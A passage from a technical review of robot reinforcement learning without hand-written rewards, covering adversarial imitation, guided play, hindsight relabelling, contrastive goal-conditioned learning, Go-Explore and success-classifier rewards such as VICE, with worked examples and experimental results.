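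The same bias is harmful when the task is to reach a goal. Suppose the expert goes from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal, while the robot initially goes from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. A perfect discriminator gives D = 1/2 for the move from 1 to 2, 2/3 for the move to the goal and 0 for the step back. With γ = 0.99, the discounted return is 1.78 for the direct route and 2.44 for the detour, so the robot learns to take the detour. In a simulation where an arm had to reach or push blocks, training with this reward failed completely even with 600 human demonstrations.

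Changing the sign creates the opposite problem. The reward log D is never positive, so the robot gains by ending the episode as soon as it can. AIRL's reward can take either sign, but it is mostly negative early in training, when the discriminator can easily tell the robot from the expert. DAC fixes this by adding an "episode over" state that the discriminator scores like any other. If the expert's episodes end soon because the task is done, the discriminator scores ending as expert-like, and the robot earns reward for it. With this change, the arm learned both block tasks quickly.

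### Discriminators that look at the wrong thing

The discriminator can use any difference between the robot and the expert to tell them apart, and the easiest difference may have nothing to do with the task. Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) showed this in *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, using simulated arms that learned from camera images and 100 human demonstrations per task. With adversarial imitation, the arm learned to lift a red block, but it mostly failed when there were two other blocks on the table, which it could ignore.

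The discriminator had memorised the 100 starting layouts in the demonstrations. It classified any attempt from another layout as the robot's, however well the arm moved, so the reward carried no information about lifting. In support of this diagnosis, the discriminator classified 25 new human demonstrations as the robot's, and training went much better when the robot's practice started from the layouts in the demonstrations.

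The problem grows as the robot improves. Early on, the discriminator can distinguish the robot from the expert by its clumsy movements. Once the robot moves like the expert, only the irrelevant differences are left. Simplifying the discriminator across the board doesn't help, because it needs to read block positions to judge a lift.

TRAIL fixes this using the first ten frames of each episode. The arm has hardly moved by then, so only irrelevant features can separate the expert's frames from the robot's. Whenever the discriminator classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses its training objective on them, which makes it unlearn those features. TRAIL also ends an attempt early once the discriminator's score has stayed above the episode's median for ten steps in a row. This keeps successful frames rare in the robot's data, so the discriminator continues to associate them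 with the expert.

With the extra blocks on the table, TRAIL earned about 180 of a possible 200 points, while adversarial imitation with only the early stopping earned about 30. Without the extra blocks, the two scored about 155 and 165, so the gain came from removing the false cue. Both methods also randomly distorted the training images, and without those distortions TRAIL's score with the extra blocks fell to about 10. TRAIL matched the human demonstrators at lifting, stacking, stacking a banana and inserting a block.

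These experiments also show that a discriminator can help a robot explore. Żołna and colleagues ran the same learning algorithm with the true sparse reward and the same demonstrations in its replay buffer, and it learned only the lifting task. TRAIL learned all four tasks without the true reward. Its discriminator scored unfinished attempts by how much they resembled the expert's, so it rewarded partial progress, which the sparse reward did not.

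A discriminator can find the right feature and still be a poor reward. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026) tests imitation on a table game in which a player hits a ball with a peg. The paper varied only the distance between peg and ball in recorded expert play and found that the discriminator's score fell steadily as the distance grew. Staying near the ball is sensible, and the expert's own hand-written reward had included it. But the scores differed so little that they made a weak training signal, and the discriminator failed as a reward. *KlaskTron-IL* suggests using a discriminator to identify such features and then writing them into a reward by hand, which would mean an engineer was designing the reward again.

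A discriminator can also become too accurate too early. If it identifies all the robot's movements with near certainty, a slightly better attempt scores almost the same as a bad one. This matters for walking robots, where adversarial motion priors, a descendant of GAIL, are now widely used, according to *Partial Motion Imitation for Learning Cart Pushing with Legged Manipulators* (2026). Adversarial motion priors compare pairs of successive states, so they need no record of the expert's actions. *PDM* (2026) gives the robot an easier target at first by training two policies. One follows the reference motion with a tracking reward, and the other learns to match whatever the first can currently do. The two stay close enough for the discriminator's reward to remain informative, and the second policy eventually reproduces the reference motion.

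### How three early attempts mislead the learner

A perfect discriminator can still lead a robot to the wrong behaviour. *Learning from Guided Play* (Ablett, Chan and Kelly, 2022) demonstrates this with a six-state model of stacking one block on another. From the start state, the gripper can reach the first block, grasp it, lift it and carry it to a position above the second block, where it stays. It can also go straight to that position without the first block. In the sixth state, the gripper has dropped the first block, and from there it returns to the start.

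An episode lasts five steps with no discounting. The true reward is −5 for taking the shortcut, +1 for each step spent above the second block, and 0 for everything else. The learner never receives this reward, but gets one demonstration of the full task and a perfect discriminator, which gives +1 for every state-action pair in the demonstration and −1 for every other pair. Staying above the second block is part of the demonstration, so it earns +1 whether or not the robot has brought the first block.

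The learner's first three episodes go as follows:

| Episode | What the gripper does | Learned reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shortcut, then stays for four steps | +3 | −1 |
| 2 | Reaches first block, drops it, returns to start, shortcut, stays for one step | −1 | −4 |
| 3 | Reaches, grasps, drops, returns to start, shortcut | −1 | −5 |
| Demonstration | Reaches, grasps, lifts, carries, stays for one step | +5 | +1 |

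The learned reward gives its highest total to the demonstration, but the learner can only estimate returns from what it has tried. After the first episode, its estimate Q is 2.7 for the shortcut and 0 for reaching towards the first block. The next two episodes start by reaching towards the first block and end in a drop. After them, Q is 0.49 for the shortcut and 0.13 for reaching towards the first block. The estimate for the shortcut has fallen because the later episodes took it with almost no time left to collect the reward for staying, but it is still the higher of the two.

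A policy that picks the action with the higher Q now takes the shortcut every time, for a true return of −1. This behaviour is a *local optimum*, meaning that small changes to it lower the score, although a very different behaviour would score higher. One complete run of the right sequence would correct the estimates, but the learner now avoids the states that lead to it. Ablett and colleagues call such a reward deceptive. It is deceptive only in combination with the learner's exploration, because the same reward would teach the task to a learner that had once carried the block all the way.

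The true reward would not have created this local optimum. Its penalty of −5 outweighs all the reward the robot can get by staying above the second block, whereas the discriminator's penalty for skipping the grasp is only 1, no more than for any other departure from the demonstration. A discriminator measures resemblance to the expert, and a robot can resemble the expert for most of a stacking run without grasping the block.

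### Practising the parts

Ablett and colleagues found the same behaviour in a simulated Franka Panda arm with two 4-centimetre blocks in a tray. DAC learned to move to the green block and hover there, but never learned to grasp the blue block it was meant to stack.

Learning from Guided Play addresses this by adding demonstrations of simpler *auxiliary tasks*: opening the gripper, closing it, reaching a block, lifting it and moving it around. Each task has its own discriminator and its own policy, though the networks share their first layers. During practice, a scheduler switches between the policies within an episode. It picks the main task half the time and one of the other tasks otherwise. In half the episodes, it follows a short hand-written sequence, such as reach, lift, stack and open the gripper. All the policies learn from a single replay buffer that stores everything the robot does.

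In the six-state example, the extra demonstration could show reaching, grasping and lifting. The discriminator for this demonstration gives −1 for staying above the second block, because that is not part of lifting, so the lifting policy is not rewarded for taking the shortcut. As it learns, it leaves the block in the air increasingly often. The main policy can take over from there and learn from the stored transitions that reaching for the first block leads to reward.

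Practising each stage separately also makes a first success far more likely. If each stage succeeds by chance one time in ten, a robot that starts each stage where the previous one ended needs only about ten attempts for its first success at each.

The experiments covered four main tasks. In Stack, the arm puts the blue block on the green one. Unstack-Stack is the same except that the green block starts on top of the blue one. In Bring, the arm moves the blue block to a marked zone, and in Insert, it fits the block into a slot with less than a millimetre to spare. The blocks started in random positions. Guided play had about 1,000 state-action pairs per task, for a total of 6,000, or 7,000 for Insert. The single-task methods received the same total, all from the main task. Ablett and colleagues trained every method with five random seeds and tested each policy on 50 new layouts in each evaluation.

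Guided play matched the expert's success rate on Stack, Unstack-Stack and Insert, where every other method did significantly worse. On Bring, guided play and single-task cloning did equally well, both falling slightly short of the expert. Multitask cloning did much worse than guided play on all four tasks. DAC, an adversarial method, did very poorly on all four, worse than cloning. Part of the reason is that Ablett and colleagues trained their cloning policies for as long as the others. When they stopped that training early, as earlier comparisons had done, cloning did dramatically worse, which suggests that those comparisons understated how well cloning can perform.

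In a further test on Stack, Ablett and colleagues kept all the demonstrations and networks but let the robot attempt only the main task. This version did worse than every version that practised the auxiliary tasks, so the extra practice mattered, not only the extra data. Choosing tasks at random worked about as well as following the hand-written sequences. Guided play still reached expert level with half the demonstrations.

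### What the extra demonstrations cost

Someone has to divide the task into useful parts and supply separate demonstrations of each. Demonstrations of opening the gripper in empty space did not teach the robot to let go of a block, so the recordings had to include releasing one. But much of the data can be reused, since 5,000 of the 6,000 pairs for Stack came from auxiliary tasks that also served other main tasks.

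The simulated robot still had to practise for two million steps, or four million for Insert. At 20 steps per second, that is 28 or 56 hours of continuous motion, not counting resets. The policies also received the exact positions of the blocks. The demonstrations came not from people but from policies that Ablett and colleagues had trained with hand-written dense rewards, many of which took considerable effort to design. The results therefore show that such demonstrations solve the exploration problem, but not how well human demonstrations would work.

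With enough data, cloning may be the better choice. In an earlier workshop paper on the method, Ablett, Chan and Kelly (2021) used nine times as many pairs per task, and single-task cloning beat guided play on Stack and Bring. DAC still failed completely at stacking with 54,000 pairs, so more demonstrations of the main task did not get it out of the local optimum. It may not be stuck on every task, since its return on Insert eventually began to rise in the later experiments. Ablett and colleagues leave open whether it would have kept improving.

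Recent methods try to improve the search without extra demonstrations. *Beyond-Expert Performance with Limited Demonstrations* (2025) adds an exploration bonus to the discriminator's reward. This could get a hovering arm to try new actions, but like other exploration bonuses, it won't necessarily lead the arm to build a stack.

*Beyond Conservatism* (2026) proposes RECON, a method that explores more selectively. It learns a model that predicts the results of actions, and trains a separate exploring policy alongside the main one. It then uses the model to simulate whether the main policy could return to expert-like behaviour from where the exploring policy ends up. This favours exploration that the robot can recover from, which matters when a block may fall out of reach. But what counts as expert-like still depends on the discriminator. If the discriminator rewards hovering over the second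 block, an arm that returns to hovering may appear to have recovered, even though it has never held the first.

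## Goal states as the task: relabelled failures and learned distances

Someone who can't demonstrate a task may still be able to describe the result, such as a box resting on a particular mark. This goal state doesn't show how to reach it, but the robot can practise using a *goal-conditioned policy*, which takes both the current state s and the goal g as inputs, so one network can learn to reach many goals. The value estimate Q(s, a) also takes the goal as an input, becoming Q(s, a, g).

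The reward can then use the same rule for every goal, giving −1 for each step on which the goal is unmet and 0 otherwise. This is as sparse as the completed-stack reward, from which the Lego arm learned nothing. But any state the robot reaches could have been the goal, so a failed attempt also shows how to reach a different goal.

### Storing a failure as a success

Andrychowicz, Wolski and colleagues (2017) built an algorithm on this observation in *Hindsight Experience Replay*. Suppose an arm has to push a box to a mark 25 cm to its right, and anything within 7 cm of the mark counts as success. The gripper takes two steps to reach the box, pushes it, and loses contact after 12 cm. The replay buffer stores every step twice, once with the real goal and once with the place where the box ended up:

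| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Box position (cm) | 0 | 0 | 4 | 9 | 12 | 12 |
| Reward if the goal is 25 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| Reward if the goal is 12 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Replacing the real goal with the substitute turns an episode that showed only that nothing worked into an example of a successful push. The substitution is valid because the goal affects which actions the robot chooses but not how the box responds to them. It requires an off-policy algorithm, since the robot wasn't trying to reach 12 cm when it acted.

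The policy can now learn to push right when the goal is 12 cm. Because the goal is a numerical input, the network will tend to act similarly for goals of 15 or 20 cm. On a later attempt at the real goal, the arm may push the box to 19 cm, which is close enough to count as a success. The substitute goals get harder as the robot improves, without anyone having to order them by difficulty.

Andrychowicz and colleagues first tested relabelling on a puzzle in which each action flips one bit in a string of n bits, and the goal is a random target string. A standard algorithm solved the puzzle for strings of up to 13 bits, and up to 50 with relabelling. They argue that an exploration bonus wouldn't help, because a 40-bit puzzle has about a trillion states and no agent can visit enough of them.

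They then trained a simulated seven-joint arm on three tasks: pushing a box across a table, hitting a puck so that it slides to a target out of reach, and lifting a box to a point in the air. Without relabelling, the algorithm solved none of them. Adding a bonus based on visit counts led to some progress, but only on sliding. With relabelling, the arm learned all three almost perfectly, in training runs of at least 160,000 episodes. Relabelling worked best when the substitute goals were positions the object reached later in the same episode, with four or eight goals for every step. It helped even when the real goal was identical in every episode, although the arm learned faster when the goals varied.

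Andrychowicz and colleagues also transferred the lifting policy to a physical arm, where it succeeded in two of five trials. After they retrained it in simulation with noise added to the measured positions, it succeeded in all five.

### When the object never moves

Now suppose the gripper misses the box. The box ends where it started, so the substitute goal is its starting position and all six rewards are 0. Any other way of missing the box would have earned the same rewards, so the robot can't learn how to move it from the stored episode. Relabelling can only use changes the robot has already caused by accident.

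In the pushing task, the gripper starts just above the table, where accidental contact with the box is fairly easy. In the lifting task, the target was 10 to 45 cm above the table, but an arm that can't grasp leaves the box on the table, so all its substitute goals are on the table too. Andrychowicz and colleagues couldn't train the arm on this task until they recorded a single state in which the gripper already held the box, and started half the episodes from it. From that state, even a random upward movement lifts the box and produces a useful substitute goal.

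They later found that the recorded grasp was unnecessary if some of the real goals were on the table. They don't say why, but it's probably because an arm that has learned to push spends more time touching the box and so has more chances to grasp it by accident. For longer tasks such as stacking, Nair and colleagues combined relabelling with demonstrations.

An alternative is to reward the arm for bringing the box closer to the target. Andrychowicz and colleagues tried several such rewards, with and without relabelling, and all failed on all three tasks. In some runs, the arm learned not to touch the box. A clumsy push often moves the box the wrong way and lowers the reward, so an arm that can't yet push accurately gets more reward by leaving the box alone. It then no longer makes the accidental contact it needs to learn from.

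### Measuring distance in steps

Straight-line distance can also be a misleading measure of progress towards the goal. Suppose two parallel corridors, each ten cells long, are separated by a wall with an opening only at the far end. The robot starts at the closed end of one corridor, and the goal is at the closed end of the other. The straight-line distance is two cells, but the shortest route takes 20 steps: nine along, two across and nine back. During the first nine steps, the straight-line distance rises from 2 to about 9.2. A robot rewarded for being close to the goal would stay where it was. Even a potential-based bonus built on this distance would penalise the robot for setting off in the right direction. A block on the wrong side of a bin wall poses the same problem, because it has to go up before it can go across.

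Hartikainen, Geng and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamical Distance Learning for Semi-Supervised and Unsupervised Skill Discovery*, measured distance by the number of steps instead. The *dynamical distance* d(s, s′) is the average number of steps the current policy takes to get from s to s′ in episodes where it visits both. A network learns it by ordinary regression. For two states from the same episode, recorded at steps i and j, training minimises

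½ (d(sᵢ, sⱼ) − (j − i))².

A run through both corridors in 20 steps would train the network to predict that the goal is 20 steps away, even though the straight-line distance through the wall is short. The reward is then −d(s, g), which rises as the number of steps to the goal falls. As the policy finds shorter routes, the network must relearn the distances from recent episodes.

The definition is flawed because it counts only the attempts that reached the goal. Suppose one path reaches the goal in two steps but usually ends in a trap, while another always reaches it in three. The network learns a distance of 2 for the risky path, however rarely it works, and a robot that moved only to reduce the distance at each step would always take it. Hartikainen and colleagues therefore use the negative distance as the reward and minimise the sum of distances over the episode, which penalises getting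 stuck in a trap far from the goal. Moving only to reduce the distance at each step also failed in their deterministic simulations, and they don't fully understand why.

A more serious limitation for exploration is that the network can't reliably estimate the distance to a state the robot has never visited. A picture of the finished task is therefore a poor goal at the start of training. Hartikainen and colleagues instead take goals from the robot's recent experience. In one version, a person looks at the final states of a few recent episodes and picks the one closest to the intended result. The robot learns to reach that state quickly, which leaves more of each episode for random exploration from there. The person then picks again.

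They used this version to teach a physical robot hand with nine joints to turn a valve by 180 degrees, using 32-by-32-pixel images. Training took eight hours, and a person made ten choices, all in the first four hours. The results were comparable to those from a hand-designed dense reward and from a success classifier that needed 20 example images. In simulation, hindsight relabelling with the same human choices learned the task from joint and valve positions but failed from images.

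Turning a valve suits this method because even a small turn is visible progress, so the person always has something to choose. But if a hand has never grasped an object, none of the recent final states will contain a grasp. Another version needs no person and always picks the visited state that seems furthest from the start. It produced running gaits in simulated robots, but Hartikainen and colleagues note that reaching distant states may not lead to any particular skill. Later models learn related measures of progress from videos of people.

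### Contrastive reinforcement learning

Dynamical distance learning still needs a reinforcement learning algorithm to turn distances into actions. Eysenbach, Zhang and colleagues (2022) removed this step in *Contrastive Learning as Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* by training a classifier whose output serves as a value estimate. The classifier takes a state, an action and a second state, and predicts whether the second state came later in the same episode.

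One network turns the state and action into a list of numbers φ(s, a), and another turns the second state into a list ψ(s′) of the same length. The score f is their inner product, φ(s, a)·ψ(s′), which is large when the two lists point in the same direction. Each training example combines a recorded state and action with two other states:

- s⁺ is a state from later in the same episode. It is one step ahead with probability 1 − γ, two steps ahead with probability γ(1 − γ), and so on, so nearby states are more common.
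- s⁻ is a state drawn in the same way from a random point in the data.

Training maximises the average of

log σ(f(s, a, s⁺)) + log(1 − σ(f(s, a, s⁻))),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns a score into a probability.

The best possible classifier follows from the same calculation as for GAIL's discriminator. Its score is the logarithm of a ratio of frequencies:

f*(s, a, g) = log [p(g | s, a) / p(g)].

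Here p(g | s, a) is the probability that a future state drawn in this way is g, and p(g) is the same probability averaged over all the data. Suppose the box is at the goal in 6% of the sampled futures after a push to the right, 1% after a push to the left and 2% overall. The scores are then ln 3 ≈ 1.10 for right and ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 for left, so the policy should push right. Dividing by p(g) doesn't affect this choice, because p(g) is the same for every action.

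Eysenbach and colleagues proved that p(g | s, a) equals the value Q for a reward of (1 − γ) times the probability of being at the goal on the next step. This makes contrastive learning a complete reinforcement learning algorithm. Unlike hindsight relabelling, it doesn't require anyone to define how close to the goal is close enough. However, the classifier estimates the chance of reaching g under the mixture of policies that collected the data, which may be much worse than the best policy. Proving that the policy keeps improving also requires discarding some of the data, which made results worse in practice.

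In simulation, this method was the only one of four that learned to move an object from one bin to another when given positions directly. From camera images, it succeeded less than half the time on that task, but the other methods made no progress. These experiments used a range of goals for practice. A robot with one distant goal seems to face the exploration problem again, because if g never appears in the data, the classifier has no evidence about which actions lead there.

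### Practising with a single distant goal

In *A Single Goal is All You Need*, Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024) found that, contrary to their expectations, this difficulty did not prevent learning. They changed contrastive reinforcement learning only in how the robot collects data, having it try to reach the one hard goal in every episode. The policy still trains on many goals taken from its own experience. It receives no demonstrations, intermediate goals or rewards, not even a signal for success.

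They tested this on three tasks with a simulated Sawyer arm and on a spiral maze. To measure the difficulty, they first ran a random policy for 600,000 episodes on each arm task and 400,000 in the maze, and it never succeeded. For the arm tasks, this puts the chance of success very probably below 1 in 200,000 per episode. The table gives the average number of episodes before the first success with a single goal:

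| Task | Episodes before first success |
|---|---|
| Put a lid on a box | 3,197 |
| Move a block to another bin | 9,329 |
| Insert a peg in a hole | 15,895 |
| Navigate a spiral maze | 11,724 |

On the arm tasks, the first success therefore came at least ten times sooner than expected from random play. A physical robot would still need a lot of practice, since at 50 milliseconds per step, the peg task's 15,895 episodes would last about 28 hours, not counting resets.

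The arm first learned to move its hand, then to nudge the object, and then to pick it up, before it had ever completed the task. It also did things that had little to do with the goal, such as punching the lid to flip it over. Once it succeeded regularly, it visited fewer new positions. All five training runs, each with a different random seed, solved the arm tasks, sometimes in different ways. On the bin task, the arm learned to flick the block over the wall in one run and to lift it across in another.

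Liu and colleagues found that the same algorithm did considerably worse on all four tasks when it practised on a mixture of easy, medium and hard goals chosen by people. Another standard algorithm rarely reached the goal with a sparse reward, with hindsight relabelling, or even with a hand-designed dense reward. With the dense reward, it collected more reward as training went on but still rarely reached the goal.

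This is the strongest evidence that a robot can explore effectively without a designed reward, but it comes from four simulated tasks, and the result depends on the details of the algorithm. When Liu and colleagues replaced the inner product with a single network that took the state, action and goal together as input, the method stopped working well. They had no theory of why the original version explored.

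### Why a single goal leads to exploration

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025) proposed an explanation in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*. If training makes φ(s, a) match the average of ψ over the states that follow, then a policy that maximises φ(s, a)·ψ(g) also maximises a discounted sum of

ψ(s)·ψ(g)

over the states it visits. This quantity measures how similar a state looks to the goal according to the network. It acts as a dense reward, although nobody wrote it down.

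At the start of training, the network gives nearly all states the same ψ, so they all resemble the goal. As the robot visits states without finding the goal, they become less similar to it, because the classifier has to tell visited states apart and what they share doesn't help. Suppose two states have the length-1 lists (0.9, 0.44) and (0.9, −0.44), where the first entry points towards the goal. Their inner product is about 0.62, so they look alike. Reducing the first entry to zero while keeping the length at 1 gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which are as different as possible and no longer resemble the goal. Unvisited states still do, so the robot goes there next. When it finally reaches the goal, the states along the successful route become similar to the goal, and the robot can follow them back to it.

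The hidden reward therefore changes from encouraging exploration to marking a route, without a separate bonus or schedule. Bastankhah and colleagues compare it to older algorithms that assume every unvisited state is as good as possible until they have tried it. They tested the explanation in several ways:

- In a Tower of Hanoi puzzle, they replaced the neural network with a short list of numbers for each state. Frequently visited states became less similar to the goal before the first success and more similar afterwards. Storing one similarity value for each pair of states instead of a list made the search about 100 times longer.
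- In a maze, they gave one patch of a room the same ψ as the goal. The agent was strongly drawn to it, and often made a detour there even on the way to the real goal.
- They gave another room the opposite of the goal's ψ, and the agent avoided it and found another route.

The detour shows how this reward could fail. If a state still looks like the goal after many visits, the robot may keep returning to it, much as the stacking arm hovered over the second block.

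The method also handled distractions better than random network distillation, the novelty bonus that Burda and colleagues tested on Montezuma's Revenge. When one room of a maze contained a number that changed at random, the agent with the novelty bonus visited 91% of all combinations of position and number, while the single-goal agent visited 36%. In the maze without the number, the single-goal agent succeeded 98% of the time and the agent with the novelty bonus succeeded 90% of the time.

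Bastankhah and colleagues give no guarantee of how many attempts the method needs, and in the worst case it could have to search every state. Their proof also assumes a simplified starting point. In experiments with unreachable goals, the version without a neural network eventually covered the whole maze, but the original method of Liu and colleagues headed towards the goal and got stuck, leaving many states unvisited. *Temporal Representations for Exploration* (2026) continues this work, using learned representations of time to explore without a task reward.

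### Much deeper networks

A learned measure of progress can also be wrong because the network is too simple. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) plotted the values that contrastive learning assigned in a maze where a four-legged "ant" must first walk away from the goal. A four-layer network gave high values near the start, apparently because the goal was close in a straight line through the wall. With 64 layers, the high values followed the corridor. Learning from steps therefore doesn't guarantee that a network will represent the route around an obstacle.

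Most reinforcement learning uses two to five layers. Wang and colleagues trained networks with up to 1,024, using a range of goals and no demonstrations or dense rewards. They scored each policy by how many of an episode's 1,000 steps it spent near the goal:

| Simulated task | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Arm, pushing (easy version) | 308 | 762 |
| Arm, picking from a bin (hard version) | 38 | 219 |
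| Ant, maze described above | 11 | 286 |
| Humanoid, open ground | 13 | 649 |
| Humanoid, U-shaped maze | 3 | 159 |

Performance often improved sharply at a particular network depth. With four layers, the humanoid fell or threw itself towards the target. With 16, it walked there, and with 256, it learned to vault over the maze wall.

To find out whether depth improved exploration or only learning, Wang and colleagues had one network collect data while a deep and a shallow network learned from it without acting. The deep learner did much better than the shallow one when the collector was deep. Both did badly when the collector was shallow, because a deeper network could not make up for experience missing from the data.

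These gains required 100 to 400 million steps of simulated practice, or 58 to 231 days at 50 milliseconds per step. In the U-shaped maze, a 1,024-layer network took 134 hours to train and a four-layer network took about three. Depth gave little benefit when Wang and colleagues trained on a fixed dataset. In the two humanoid mazes, a standard algorithm with a shallow network learned faster at first and did about as well in the end.

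### Returning before exploring

Go-Explore, the algorithm in *First return, then explore* (2020), relies less on a learned reward and changes where exploration begins. It keeps an archive of states it has reached, repeatedly picks one, returns to it, and only then tries new actions. In a simulator it can return by loading the saved state, so it never has to repeat the steps that led there. Later searches can start from any promising new state it adds to the archive. Once it has found successful sequences, a second phase trains a policy to perform them reliably.

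The robot test used a simulated arm that had to pick up an object and put it on one of four shelves, with a reward only for placing it on the chosen shelf. Go-Explore quickly and reliably found successful action sequences for all four shelves. An agent using a count-based bonus found no reward and failed to learn to grasp. *First return, then explore* attributes this failure to *derailment*, in which an agent heads back towards a promising state but its random exploratory actions knock it off course before it arrives. Grasping is especially vulnerable because opening the fingers once is enough to lose the object.

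Resuming from saved states has the same advantage as practising the parts of a task separately, because the probabilities of succeeding at each stage no longer multiply. Go-Explore can't identify the promising saved states in advance, so some of its attempts start from states that lead nowhere.

A physical robot can't load a saved state, so it has to return both itself and the objects to that state. The goal-reaching policy of Hartikainen and colleagues does this for the valve. If the arm drops a block out of reach, a person has to put it back.

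## Rewards from examples of success

A single goal state often specifies too much. A photograph of a mug on a coaster, for example, also fixes the direction of the handle, the lighting and the position of the arm, none of which matter. A person can instead supply many examples of success that share only the desired result. Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) point out in *Replacing Rewards with Examples* that someone providing these examples does not need to know how the robot could do the task. The person can arrange the scene with two hands even if the robot has one arm, or look for suitable pictures online.

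The examples show neither how to reach success nor what failure looks like. A success classifier estimates the probability that the task is done in a given state or image, and training one also requires examples of failure, which must come from another source. How reliable the reward remains as the robot practices depends largely on that source.

### A classifier trained once and frozen

The simplest procedure is to let the robot move at random, treat the states it visits as failures, and train the classifier to distinguish them from the examples of success. The classifier then stays fixed while reinforcement learning maximises its output.

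Suppose a robot must push a mug onto a coaster under an overhead camera. A robot moving at random rarely comes near the coaster, so nearly all the negative examples show it bare, while every success example shows it covered by a mug. A network can separate the two sets perfectly by checking whether the coaster is visible. When the robot trains on this reward, it may hold its gripper over the coaster by chance and receive a high score. The learning algorithm then makes that movement more likely, and the robot ends up hiding the coaster in every episode. Singh and colleagues describe policies exploiting frozen classifiers in this way, by reaching states unlike any in the classifier's training data.

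High accuracy on test images doesn't rule this out. In *Neural Task Success Classifiers for Robotic Manipulation from Few Real Demonstrations*, Mohtasib, Ghalamzan and colleagues (2021) trained classifiers on five demonstrations per task. In each demonstration, a person guided the robot's hands and touched a sensor on its head when the task was done. An ordinary image network classified 82.4% of test images correctly across five kitchen tasks. Accuracy rose to 97.3% when they also trained the network to predict how much of the task had elapsed and to ignore differences between the training and test surroundings. For the task of placing a carrot on a plate, this network rejected all 311 test images that didn't show success.

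But a classifier that wrongly accepts 1% of failures would still have about a 4% chance of passing that test. Mohtasib and colleagues recorded ten images per second. At that rate, an hour of practice produces 36,000 images, and if all of them showed failures, the classifier would wrongly accept about 360. Training also draws the policy back to whichever images scored well, so it doesn't sample them at random. Mohtasib and colleagues left using their classifiers as rewards to future work.

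### Success as an event

Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018), in *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, proposed a method known as VICE, which keeps retraining the classifier on the robot's own behaviour. They start from a variable eₜ that equals 1 if the success event happens at step t and 0 otherwise. The robot never observes this variable and only has an estimate of its probability. The reward is the logarithm of that estimate:

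r(s, a) = log p(e = 1 | s, a).

In many tasks, the probability of success depends only on the state. The reward is 0 when success is certain, −0.69 when its probability is 0.5, and −4.6 when its probability is 0.01.

Adding up logarithms is the same as multiplying probabilities, so a robot that maximises the ordinary sum of these rewards is trying to make the event happen at every step. That is right for balancing, but wrong for a task that only needs doing once. Fu and colleagues therefore let the user choose between several objectives, which they call queries. ALL asks for the event at every step, AT asks for it at one particular step, and ANY asks for it at least once. For ANY, the probability of success from step t onwards is

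βₜ = pₜ + (1 − pₜ)βₜ₊₁,

where pₜ is the probability of the event at step t.

The ALL and ANY queries can rank the same paths differently. Suppose the event probabilities on a three-step path are 0.1, 0.1 and 0.9, and on another they are 0.5 throughout. ALL gives the paths 0.009 and 0.125, so it ranks the second higher even though that path never gets very close to success. ANY gives them 0.919 and 0.875, which puts the path that ends well first. In a simulation where an arm throws a block at a target, the average distance from the target was about the same under both queries, but the closest approach was 0.25 with ANY and 0.36 with ALL.

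To learn the probabilities from success examples, VICE repeats three steps:

1. The robot practises with its current policy.
2. The classifier trains on the success examples as positives and the states the robot has just visited as negatives.
3. The policy trains on the updated reward, using the chosen query.

VICE's classifier has the same fixed form as AIRL's, with the learned event probability in place of exp(f), so the policy again gets a bonus for keeping its actions varied. Eysenbach and colleagues treat VICE as the same algorithm as AIRL, except that it uses success examples instead of demonstrations.

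The second step defends against exploitation. When the robot learns to hide the coaster with its gripper, images of the hidden coaster are added to the negatives, and none of the success examples closely resemble them. The classifier's optimal output for those images falls towards 0, so the trick stops producing a high reward. Once the robot starts succeeding, images of real success appear in both the success examples and the negatives. If such an image is equally common in the two sets, the optimal output is 0.5, which is still far above the output for a false success. However, the classifier corrects for a trick only after the robot has found it, and the robot may find several tricks before it finds how to do the task.

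Fu and colleagues compared VICE with a frozen classifier and with the true sparse reward, which pays 1 inside a region around the goal and 0 elsewhere. The table gives the average final distance from the goal with the ANY query, so lower is better:

| Simulated task | Success examples | Frozen classifier | VICE | True sparse reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point moving through a maze, from images | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.23 | 0.11 |
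| Four-legged "ant" with a goal 3 m away | 500 | 3.93 | 0.62 | 1.01 |
| Arm pushing a cylinder, from images | 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 0.17 |

With the frozen classifier, the ant finished farther from the goal than it had started. VICE did better than the frozen classifier on all three tasks, and it also beat the true reward on the ant and pushing tasks. The ant's results varied so much between runs that VICE's lead over the true reward means little there, but its lead on pushing was clear. On pushing, VICE did about as well as a hand-written dense reward based on the distances from the arm to the cylinder and from the cylinder to the goal.

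A learned reward can work better than the true one because it is not entirely sparse. A neural network probably rates a cylinder 5 cm from the goal as more similar to the success examples than one 20 cm away, so the reward rises as the cylinder approaches. This is not guaranteed, because the classifier is trained to separate successes from everything else, and a perfect classifier would give the robot no more guidance than the sparse reward. *MURAL* (2021) keeps the policy's states as negatives but makes the classifier's estimates reflect its uncertainty.

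These tasks also suited the method because the ant can get slightly closer with any step in the right direction, and the pushing arm can move the cylinder by bumping into it, without grasping. Supervision was also plentiful, since a simulator can produce 10,000 success images automatically, whereas a person who took five seconds over each would need 14 hours. Practice on the ant and pushing tasks ran to 1,000 batches of 10,000 steps, which is almost six days of continuous motion at 50 milliseconds per step.

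### Asking about the most promising images

Singh and colleagues used the method on a physical robot arm by combining an off-policy version of VICE with questions to a person. The robot starts with a modest number of success examples. During practice, it occasionally shows the person an image it has collected and asks whether the task is done. If the person says yes, the robot adds the image to the success examples.

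The robot asks the person whether the image with the highest classifier score shows a success. If it doesn't, the policy is probably already learning to exploit that kind of mistake. If it does, the image is a new success example, which a random choice would rarely find early in training because nearly all the robot's states are failures. Choosing images this way means the person has to label only a tiny fraction of them, whereas labelling them all would amount to supplying the reward by hand.

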